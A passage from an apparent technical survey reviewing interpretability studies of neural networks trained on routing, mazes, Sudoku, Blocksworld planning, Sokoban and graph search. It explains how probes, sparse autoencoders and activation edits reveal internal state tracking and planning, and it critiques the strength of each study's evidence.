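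### Predicting later moves

A network can choose the right next city without planning the cities after it, so Askari and colleagues trained linear probes to predict where it would go several moves later. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of steps ahead. Each probe scored every unvisited city from that city's hidden state and predicted the one with the highest score. The correct answer was the city the network went on to visit, whether or not it was a good choice.

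LEHD's hidden states predicted its moves well two or three steps ahead, while those of AM and POMO predicted little beyond the next move. Because many tours go to the nearest city, the researchers repeated the test using only the points where LEHD did not go next to the nearest unvisited city. The table shows the results for the fifth decoder layer on 500 cities.

| Steps ahead | All moves | Next move not to the nearest city |
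|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 17.4% |

The restricted scores are still high, since guessing among hundreds of unvisited cities would succeed less than 1% of the time. They rule out the simplest explanation, that the probe follows a chain of nearest cities from the current one, but the probe could still use distance in other ways. When LEHD skips the nearest city, it may well visit that city one or two moves later, and a probe could exploit this by predicting the skipped city. The study doesn't include a probe trained on distances alone, which would show how much of the 56.2% comes from such clues.

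The researchers also tested whether LEHD uses this information. At a given point in a route, they forced the network to take its second choice of next city and recorded the cities it visited afterwards. They then returned to the original point and steered the hidden states of those later cities along the probes' directions, without changing the hidden states of either candidate for the next move. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice. Steering by the same amount in random directions, or steering cities from other points further along the route, had little effect.

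In a second experiment, which did not use hidden states, the researchers moved the later cities closer together on the map. This should make the second choice more attractive, and LEHD's preference again shifted towards it. POMO's shifted much less. Together these results are good evidence that LEHD looks a few moves ahead before it chooses, which is part of a working procedure for the task. They don't show that it compares complete tours.

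The researchers patched LEHD by replacing the start city's vector with that of a city already visited, so that the tour seemed to have to end at a different city. They did this before the decoder, which made it close to changing the input problem. When the replacement lay in nearly the opposite direction from the start city, as seen from the current city, LEHD tended to visit the remaining cities in reverse. Its new order overlapped 54% with the reversed original and 39% with the original. POMO almost ignored the change, with overlaps of 5% and 96%.

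POMO's tours fit that result. They sweep clockwise around the map while moving back and forth between its edge and its middle, and AM's tours sweep anticlockwise. This pattern depends partly on training. After training on clustered maps, POMO moved back and forth within each cluster before going to the next, and its tours' excess length on clustered maps of 500 cities fell from 43.5% to 24.7%.

### Features without labels, and a practical use

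All these probes test for a property that a researcher chose beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without such a choice, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large set. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction.

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last encoder layer of a network whose tours on 100 cities were close to optimal. The autoencoder had four times as many directions as the hidden state had entries, and at most a tenth of them could be active for any city. Some directions were active for cities on the outer boundary of the map, some for cities in dense clusters, and some for cities along a dividing line. Boundary cities matter because the shortest tour always visits them in their order around the edge.

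These directions could plausibly be part of how the network finds a tour, but the researchers judged each one by eye from plots of ten overlaid maps. They describe the analysis as mainly correlational. They did not change any direction to see whether the tour changed, or compare the results with those from an untrained network.

In *Beyond Solving* (2026), the same three researchers tested whether hidden states could be used to answer planners' questions about a route, such as which stop to drop when there isn't time for all of them. They used a network for real road maps, where the journey from A to B can take longer than the one back. They found the right answers by removing each stop in turn and solving the route again, which is slow. A probe then ranked the stops in one forward pass.

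With 100 stops, a probe on the hidden states ranked the best stop to drop among its top five 69.8% of the time. A probe on the raw distances and coordinates reached 30.9%, and a simple rule that joins the two neighbours of the dropped stop reached 65.5%. But the simple rule picked the single best stop more often than the hidden-state probe, 42.4% against 36.1%. With 500 stops, the raw-input probe had a higher top-five rate than the hidden-state probe, 34.1% against 25.0%. On a second task, finding the link whose loss would lengthen the route most, combining hidden states with raw inputs worked best at both sizes.

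These comparisons measure what the network contributes beyond the input. The network does add information, but the amount varies, and it grew during training as the network became a better solver. The results also depend on which part of the network is probed. On 100 cities, a probe of LEHD's encoder ranked the best stop in its top five 40% of the time, against 70% for POMO, although LEHD solves such maps about as well as POMO. LEHD computes most of what it needs later, in its decoder. The scores in that comparison are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests very small test sets.

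### What carries over to language models

The methods used on routing networks carry over to language models better than the findings do. A researcher could ask a language model to write a tour, probe its hidden states for links in the best tour or for cities it will visit later, and repeat the test on problems where going to the nearest city is the wrong choice. But a routing network starts with one vector per city that contains the exact position, while a language model first has to assemble each coordinate from digits spread over several tokens and connect it to the city's name. A probe could fail because of a problem at this first step, which would not show whether the model searches for a good tour.

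A language model also has no masking, so it has to keep track of which cities it has already written, whereas software does this for AM, POMO and LEHD. Its hidden states for the listed cities don't change once it has read them, so they are more like the fixed vectors in AM and POMO than the recomputed ones in LEHD. Any planning that depends on the current position would have to happen in the tokens it writes.

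The advantage these networks gain from training on one problem may not last outside their training conditions. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) retested representative networks on unfamiliar instances and found that many did worse than simple rules such as going to the nearest city. In tests by Askari and colleagues, POMO, trained on 100 cities, produced tours of 500 random cities that were 34% longer than the shortest, while the nearest-city rule's tours are typically about 25% longer. POMO's good probe scores on small maps are therefore not evidence of a general procedure. They show that a transformer can learn to represent parts of a solution, but a general language model gets far less training on any one such problem.

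The effect of the training objective is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared POMO trained by reinforcement learning with a version trained on solved tours, and the probes gave nearly the same scores. LEHD is trained to predict the next city, which resembles a language model's objective of predicting the next token, and this was enough to produce hidden states that encode information about the next few moves. However, LEHD was trained on solved tours, and little of the text that language models learn from has that form.

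## Reading and editing the puzzle state in models trained on mazes, Sudoku and planning

A short program can work out the exact position in a maze, Sudoku grid or box-pushing game after every move, so researchers can check a position decoded from a network's hidden states against the true one. They can also alter the decoded position inside the network and predict which move the altered position calls for. Most of these tests use small networks trained on a single puzzle.

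### Openings in a maze

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) studies small transformers trained on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the pairs of neighbouring cells with an opening between them, in random order, followed by a start cell and a target cell. The network then writes the path one cell at a time. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of the four sides of every cell to predict whether there was a wall. All the probes read the hidden state of a single token, the marker that opens the path, so they could succeed only if the network had gathered the connections listed across the prompt into one vector.

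The best network had done this by its second layer, where the probes were more than 90% accurate. Part of that accuracy requires no information about the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there. In a six-by-six maze with no loops and no unreachable cells, always predicting a wall around the edge and an opening everywhere else would be right 65% of the time.

The network sometimes produced illegal paths even though probes could recover the maze from it. On new six-by-six mazes it reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls, so at least 15% of its paths reached the target by crossing a wall. Some of the other networks solved mazes well even though the probes could not recover the maze from them. The best network's representation of the maze improved at the same stages of training as its performance, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues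 call suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses the representation.

### Switching openings on and off

Earlier attempts to change a network's path by editing the directions found by maze probes had failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tried again with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Narad and colleagues later applied to a routing network. It addresses a problem called *superposition*: a network can store more features than its hidden state has entries if it lets their directions overlap. In the usual design, the autoencoder turns a hidden state *h* into a longer list of feature strengths *f* and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

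$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j .$$

The second term keeps the number of active features small. Here *f* had four times as many entries as the hidden state, and on average 21 to 28 were active per token.

Two new networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer copied information about the two cells of each listed opening to the semicolon that followed it. The autoencoder found features at the semicolons that represented particular openings. Terry had one feature per opening, while Stan also had a feature that was active for all openings. This extra feature may explain the earlier failures, since a probe's direction would mix the two kinds of feature and an edit along it would disturb both.

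Spies and colleagues set an opening's feature to a high value at every semicolon to add the opening, and to zero to remove it. They checked whether the network's path suited the altered maze. Adding openings worked better than removing them in both networks. The researchers suggest that the networks rely more on signs that an opening exists than on the lack of such signs.

There are simpler explanations. Stan failed at removal because it had learned a separate vector for each position in the text and could not handle prompts longer than those in training. It failed on the longer prompts that contained the extra opening even before the edit. The two edits also differed in size. Adding wrote the opening at every semicolon in the prompt, while removing deleted it only from the one semicolon that held it. The tokens for the two cells stayed in the prompt, so later layers could still have read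 the opening from them, much as Jiang's small networks kept a second copy of a deleted property.

Editing the maze model Stan's internal state to add an opening worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan failed when the same opening was added to the prompt, making it longer. So its later layers could sometimes use more openings than the model could read from text.

### A map with unreliable routes

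These maze studies were early and used small networks. Newer work has applied similar edits to a much larger network and explained some of its mistakes. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined a 48-layer transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan. Its prompt gives a start, a destination and the turns so far, so the network had to learn the street plan during training. Vafa and colleagues had concluded that it was far from learning the plan, because the map implied by its routes looked nothing like the real one.

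Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the network's hidden states for each of 4,516 intersections, and could recognise 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then overwrote the encoded position with an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded with the turn that leads from the inserted intersection to the destination, by the lenient standard of one successful test scene per intersection. The evidence that the network also represents the streets is good but less complete. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the correct next intersection became more active than any other in 76.6% of cases.

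The bad routes came from superposition. The 4,516 directions lie mostly within 244 of the hidden state's 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. Late in a long route that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the current one. In failures of this kind, removing the interference from the hidden states eliminated 80% of the probability on illegal turns. This supports the researchers' view that the network represents the map well but sometimes misrepresents its current position.

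*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) reports that a conventional transformer learned to predict the results of moves in simple cases, but was less accurate with larger mazes, longer sequences and harder rules. A transformer's success in learning a good map of one city therefore does not show that transformers can learn to track any maze.

### Candidates in Sudoku

A Sudoku solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. The *candidate set* of an empty cell is the set of digits that its row, column and box do not yet contain:

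$$\mathrm{cand}=\{1,\dots,9\}\setminus(\text{row}\cup\text{column}\cup\text{box}).$$

If a cell's row contains 1, 4 and 7, its column contains 2, 4 and 9, and its box contains 1, 5 and 6, its candidates are 3 and 8. If someone then writes an 8 elsewhere in the column, only 3 is left, and the cell is a *naked single*.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles, showing it the cells in the order a rule-based solver had filled them (*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, 2024). It solved 87.2% of new puzzles, or 94.2% when software kept track of the five most probable partial answers.

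To see whether the model tracked candidates, the researchers tested it on every empty cell, including cells it would not have filled next. If the solver had *k* candidates for a cell, the researchers measured how many of them were among the *k* digits the model scored highest. The overlap averaged 93.2% with 35 cells filled and rose to 99.4% with 75 filled. Random guessing would give an average overlap of *k*/9, or 33% for three candidates.

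Shah and colleagues call this linear probing, but they trained no probe and looked only at the model's output. A model could score well by ranking digits already in the row, column or box below the rest. The solver's candidate sets are sometimes smaller than the definition above gives, because the solver also uses harder rules that compare several cells. The paper does not report the overlap separately for the cells where this happens, so it is unclear whether the model makes the harder eliminations. The rise towards 99% is also weak evidence that the model tracks candidates, since most empty cells in a nearly full grid have only one, and matching it only requires knowing the answer.

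In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (May 2026), Kniazev and Fijalkow studied a model of the same size. They trained it on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones. They then applied linear probes to its hidden state at the marker that ends the list of given digits. They counted a prediction of a cell's candidates as correct only if the probes were right about all nine digits.

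| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a given cell | 81 | 0.80 |
| Whether a digit is a candidate for a given cell | 729 | 1.00 |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 1.00 |

The last two results are linked because a digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. A weighted sum that can read those three facts can therefore also read the candidates. To find out whether the model stores the candidates or the three facts, the researchers compared the directions of the candidate probes. If each direction were the sum of three separate ones, for row, column and box, the directions for two cells that share only a row would have a cosine of 1/3, and those for two cells that share a row and a box would have a cosine of 2/3. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65,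 so the model seems to store which digits each row, column and box contains.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then edited this information in the hidden state from just before the model placed a digit. They replaced the values along the three directions for that digit's row, column and box with those from just after the placement. The edited state represents a grid that already contains the digit, so placing it should be illegal. At the layer where the edit had the largest effect, the placement's score fell by about 25 points from an average of 16.8, and the model's top choice changed in over 99% of cases.

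That second figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The same edit changed the top choice in 95% to 99% of cases in the three earliest layers, although the study's other tests suggest that this representation forms only in the fourth. Several placements are often legal at once, so a small disturbance may be enough to change which one the model ranks first. The study reports no comparison with edits in random directions.

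Their other interventions had better controls. Some attention heads lower the scores of digits already present in a particular group of rows, columns or boxes. When the researchers replaced one such head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in that head's region rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points, while those in a comparison region fell slightly. They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each activate when one particular cell is a naked single and raise the scores of all nine digits for that cell. By then the correct digit already has the highest score for the cell in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron's effect is to make the model fill that cell next. On grids with two naked singles, disabling the neuron for the cell that the model was about to fill reduced the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59 and raised the score of the other cell's placement by only 0.7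 points.

This is close to a complete explanation of one kind of move. It covers naked singles, which need no guessing, in one model.

### Facts and legal moves in planning problems

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) took the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's general language model, and trained it further on two planning problems. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages. The state is a list of *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements such as "block 1 is on block 2". An action is valid if the predicates it requires are true. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

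After this training, the models solved about 99% of new problems of the sizes seen in training. The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, added each possible next action separately, and averaged the hidden states over that action's tokens. They trained one probe to predict whether the action was valid, and others to predict whether each predicate would be true after it.

The probe for valid actions was almost perfect from the middle layers onwards. The predicate probes perfectly predicted whether the arm was empty, but did poorly at predicting which block was on which. In Logistics, they did worst at predicting where each package was.

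The perfect score is weak evidence that the model tracks the state. The arm is always full after "pick up" and "unstack" and always empty after "put down" and "stack", so the probe only had to recognise the action's name. The probes did poorly at identifying which block is on which, a task that requires memory of earlier moves. Yet the model needs some of these facts to tell whether unstacking one block from another is valid. It may work out the facts about those two blocks when it reads the action, without keeping a full list that a probe could read at any time.

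Emami and colleagues also checked the model's output probabilities. They counted how often, at a given step, every valid action had a higher average token probability than every invalid one:

| Plans used in training | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid moves | 80% | 82% |
| Random valid moves that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 33% |
| Efficient plans from a conventional planner | 9% | 4% |

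The researchers take the low scores as a sign that a model's internals can distinguish actions that its output does not. The low scores of the models trained on efficient plans have a less surprising explanation. These models learned to write the next good move, and a valid move that leads nowhere is as unlikely in such plans as an invalid one. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they fail to use what they know about validity. The study did not test whether they use it, because it did not edit any hidden states.

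### A plan that researchers can watch and change

The most complete evidence of internal planning in a trained puzzle solver comes from a network that is not a language model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the rules. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps a memory and updates it by running the same layers again. The memory is shaped like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and the network runs through its layers three times before each move.

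Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the next box would leave it, if either ever happened, using the agent's later moves as labels. Probes on the 32 numbers for a single square did far better than probes on the visible board, so they were using information that the network had computed. Drawn as arrows, the predictions for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

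The researchers could also see the plan form. In some hand-picked games, the arrows first showed a short route that would not work, then switched to a longer one. The researchers also held the agent still for five moves in each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. On average, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves better as the extra runs went on.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the plan by building levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction at the squares of the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level using the long route.

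| Layer edited | Player's route | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, and the results for random directions varied widely. But the edits specified only the first step of the long route and the network worked out the rest, which a stored sequence of moves could not explain.

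In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan of a network of the same design without probes. Of the 96 numbers that the network keeps for each square, 59 directly represent planned movements. Deleting what those 59 had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the numbers for the player's movements changed the agent's next move as intended 53.2% of the time, while editing along a probe's direction did so 20.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that the probes had also picked up numbers that merely correlate with the plan.

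Taufeeque and colleagues could then read the planning method from the network's weights. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers deleted the weights responsible, both routes stayed active. The network does not explicitly count route length, but it tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Based on these findings, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and a network trained on ten-by-ten boards then solved a forty-by-forty level.

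### Knowing the position and searching from it

A network can identify legal moves from a representation of the puzzle's current state, but choosing well among them often requires representing and comparing future positions. The Manhattan network shows that these abilities can be largely separate. Besides its map, it has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When they deleted the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Even the intact compass only favours turns towards the goal, a heuristic that requires no comparison of routes.

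Emami and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned planners, which had trained on problems with three to five blocks, on new problems with six. The models trained on random moves wrote plans with no invalid actions 72% of the time, but none of those plans reached the goal. The models' hidden states still distinguished valid from invalid actions.

Much of the difficulty in Sudoku is finding a cell that can be filled now. Shah and colleagues' model filled 94.2% of cells correctly by itself and 99.0% when the solver supplied the position of the next cell. A version that had to fill the cells from top left to bottom right often had to work out a hard cell in one step, and it solved only 7.2% of puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow's model can also guess and backtrack. It writes one marker when it starts a guess and another when it abandons one, so the text records the search and each forward pass only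 has to work out the next step.

The Sokoban network searches internally, since its memory holds competing routes before it makes a move. Unlike a language model, it has a place in memory for every square of the board and can run the same layers again before moving, and both features help it search.

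## Algorithms reconstructed from transformers trained on graph search and satisfiability

Taufeeque and colleagues explained how the Sokoban network stores, extends and compares its routes. Several groups have tried to do the same for small transformers trained on graph search or logic formulas. They aim to describe what each layer computes from the previous layer's results, in enough detail to write the description as a program and compare it with the network.

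### Tracing one answer back through the layers

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on directed acyclic graphs of up to 41 nodes. The input lists a graph's edges in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node, and the transformer has to name the next node on a path to the goal. Unlike in a language model, every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

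Their method takes one input at a time and works out which attention weights mattered for the answer, and why.

1. Run the network normally and record its hidden states, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, change each weight with which the final token attends to another token, first to zero and then to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the original answer by more than 0.4, mark the weight as important. The large value catches cases where a token attends strongly to every token except one and the exception carries the information.
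3. Change every weight in the earlier layers in the same way. Mark a weight as important if the change lowers the answer's score by more than 0.4 or clearly alters one of the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, find the parts of the input that it depends on. Replace one node's number throughout the input with an unused number, or delete one token's position, and recompute the match between the two tokens while holding attention in earlier layers fixed.
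5. Chain the explained operations together, starting from the first layer. At the outset each token's state contains only its own number and position. An attention operation counts as explained if the two tokens' states already contain everything it depends on. The receiving token's state then also contains the features that the operation used. Discard any operation that does not lead to the output.

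The fourth step shows what a token has stored. Suppose the token for node 1 attends to the token for node 3. If replacing the number 3 changes node 1's side of the match, then node 1's state must already have contained a 3. Together, the five steps produce a *computation graph* for that input, which shows what information moved where in each layer.

### Path merging

Saparov and colleagues then checked whether these graphs fit a procedure they call *path merging*. Each node's token stores the set of nodes that can be reached from it. In every layer, the token attends to a node at the far edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. All nodes do this at once. On a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→…→9, the sets grow like this:

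| After layer | Node 1 reaches | Node 3 reaches | Node 5 reaches | Steps covered from node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 6–9 | 4 |
| 4 | 2–9 | 4–9 | 6–9 | 8 |

In layer 2, node 1 copies from node 2, which already reaches 3. In layer 3 it copies from node 3, which reaches 5, and in layer 4 from node 5, which reaches 9. Following one edge per layer would take eight layers instead of four. After *k* layers, each node's set of reachable nodes can extend up to 2^(*k*−1) steps, or 32 for a six-layer network. A network can then answer by picking a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. It could instead store, for each node, the nodes that can reach it.

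The researchers analysed 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 20. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. This held for almost all inputs in the trained models, but not in a network with random weights.

The comparison with the untrained network shows that the method does not find path merging everywhere, but it is a weaker check on whether the trained network uses only path merging. The analysis discards any attention operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node connected to the start or the goal, so it would miss a second procedure running alongside path merging. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. They did not run path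 merging as a separate program to see whether it makes the same mistakes as the network.

Many of the merges were smaller than they could have been. In layer 4 of the example, node 1 might copy from a token for node 5 that so far holds only 6 and 7, and so reach 7 instead of 9. Training put little pressure on the network to make larger merges, because six layers are more than enough for the longest lookahead in its graphs, 20. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a second model, trained on lookaheads up to 12, could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Its training examples limited its range, although its depth would have allowed longer lookaheads.

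### How the training graphs decide what a network learns

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating training graphs and found that the network learned path merging only when there was no easier way to solve the task.

The *naive distribution* places the nodes in a line, draws random arrows from left to right, and picks a start and a goal at random. Most of these problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur. A network trained on these problems did poorly on larger lookaheads, including 5, which it had rarely seen.

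The *star distribution* uses star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches. It provides long lookaheads, but every graph has the same kind of shape. No arrow enters the start node and exactly one enters every other node, so a solver working backwards from the goal has only one arrow to follow at each step. A network trained on star graphs did fairly well on the third distribution and less well on naive graphs.

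The *balanced distribution* removes both weaknesses. Each graph has a path of a chosen length and wrong branches that are at least as long. A chain leads into the start so the start doesn't stand out, and extra nodes have up to three incoming and three outgoing edges. Every lookahead from 1 to 20 is equally common. A network trained on these graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph.

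Transformers can also learn a shortcut when their training graphs are too hard. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a random 20-node graph are connected by a path. The models got every pair right on almost all new graphs of the same kind, but on almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate ten-node groups in which every node was linked to every other node in its group.

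The second failure suggests that the networks had learned to count neighbours. This works well on random graphs, where a node with many neighbours is usually connected to other such nodes. In the two separate groups, every node has nine neighbours, so the rule wrongly treats all the nodes as connected.

Ye and colleagues proved how far a simplified transformer can see. Each node begins with a list of its direct neighbours, and a layer updates all the lists *H* at once by computing

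$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(HWH^{\top}\right)H .$$

With suitable weights *W*, two nodes match if their lists overlap, and each then copies the other's list. If every list covers *r* steps, two nodes up to 2*r* steps apart can overlap, and copying adds another *r*, so the range triples with each layer. In path merging it only doubles, because a node copies from nodes already in its own set. A network with *L* layers can handle any graph whose *diameter*, the longest shortest path between connected nodes, is at most 3^*L*. No network of this type with non-negative weights can handle every graph of diameter 3^*L* + 1.

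Two layers are therefore enough for a ten-node chain, whose diameter is 9. Ye and colleagues also proved that training on graphs within the limit pushes the weights towards this algorithm, while training on too many graphs beyond it pushes them towards the neighbour-counting rule. Both the simplified networks and standard transformers learned the algorithm when trained only on graphs within the limit.

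This is compatible with the success of the balanced distribution, which deliberately includes long searches, because a six-layer network can in theory merge paths of up to 32 steps and the lookaheads only go up to 20. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that the graph's shape also matters when a network has to learn the graph from training examples instead of reading it in the prompt. The networks learned connectivity on grid-like graphs, but had more trouble as the number of dimensions rose.

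Even on balanced graphs, training often failed on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. After 236 million examples, the share of networks that had learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. A lack of depth doesn't explain the failures, since eight layers could in theory cover 128 steps.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of 31 nodes, they got stuck at the same mediocre level of performance sooner, but did not consistently need less training to get past it. Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were enough to learn it, but larger graphs were still harder. The researchers concluded that scale alone will not make transformers search robustly, though they allowed that much larger models, or training that begins with easy graphs,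 might change this. Their own networks were tiny, so their conclusion about scale extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

A tree has only one path between any two nodes, which allows a simpler method than path merging. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a six-layer transformer that reads a tree of 16 nodes and writes the path from the root to a chosen end node. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

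The network uses *backward chaining*, working back from the goal. In the first layer, an attention head copies each edge's first node onto the token for its second node. Linear probes on that second token identified the whole edge with an F1 score of 1.00 after the layer, compared with 0.11 before it. The same layer copies the goal to the final token.

In each later layer, an attention head called a *deduction head* finds the edge that leads into the node it has reached and copies that edge's first node to the final token. If the path ends B→C→goal, layer 2 adds C and layer 3 adds B. One layer prepares the edges, and the remaining layers can trace the path back five edges. The solution for the earlier star graph works backwards in the same way.

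To test the account, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*. If a head in layer 3 really writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be the same for any tree with the same node in that place. The researchers therefore replaced the head's output with its output from another such tree. They measured the share of performance that survived as

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}},$$

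where each *L* is the average prediction error, or loss: after the replacement, for uniform guessing, and for the untouched network. The share was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching, because the account predicts which replacements should leave the answer unchanged.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in the tree. It stores these partial routes on tokens that are no longer useful, such as commas, and joins them to the route from the goal in the last layers. A probe recovered the partial routes with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing those tokens' states with states from other trees had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. The joining step resembles path merging, though the network still does most of the climbing one edge at a time.

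When neither method reaches far enough, the network uses a fallback rule. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a long path can't continue through a childless node. The evidence for this comes from probes and from inspecting the weights, so the rule is less firmly established than the climbing. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

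Climbing one node at a time works in a tree because each node has only one parent. In the balanced graphs, several arrows can enter a node, so a backward search must track several nodes at once, as path merging does with its sets.

### Coordinates for edges

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write a shortest path through undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They found that the transformers learned a method that involves no step-by-step search. The best version reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs it had not seen.

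Their account begins with the *line graph*, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these nodes are linked if the original edges share an endpoint. The *normalised Laplacian* of the line graph is a table of numbers with

$$\bar L_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & i=j\\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & i \text{ and } j \text{ linked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the number of links at *i*. Its *eigenvectors* are lists of numbers that the table only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge coordinates that tend to be similar for nearby edges.

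For a chain of five nodes, 1–2–3–4–5, the first of these eigenvectors gives:

| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

Suppose the current node is 2 and the target is 5. The edges at node 2 have coordinates 1.00 and 0.71, and the only edge at node 5 has coordinate −1.00. Edge 2–3, at 0.71, is closer to the target's edge (a distance of 1.71 rather than 2.00), so the next node is 3. Repeating the comparison leads to 4 and then to 5. Cohen and colleagues call this method *Spectral Line Navigation*.

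The network's attention fits the procedure. In the second layer of the four-head version, one head attended to edges at the current node and another to edges at the target, each more than 20 times as strongly as to other edges. In the first layer's hidden states, distances between edges had a correlation of 0.92 with distances between their coordinates. This correlation is for an average over 100 renumbered and shuffled copies of each graph. In a single run, an edge's state can reflect only the edges listed before it.

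Run as a separate program, the algorithm scored 99.32%, almost the same as the network, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses the algorithm. One eigenvector was enough for only about 80% of graphs. For the rest, the researchers added more, apparently until the program found the shortest path, which the network has no way to check. Two methods that are each right 99% of the time will also agree on most graphs even if they work differently, so checking whether they fail on the same graphs would be more informative.

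Cohen and colleagues also tested a prediction that a network needs at least as many entries in its hidden states as a graph has edges. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges. Networks with 64 or more entries learned the task, and one with 32 failed. The 32-entry network succeeded when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges but failed when the limit was 35. However, any method that gives each edge its own direction in the hidden state would have the same requirement. No experiment altered the coordinates inside the network to see whether it would output a different route.

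### A search, or associations between tokens?

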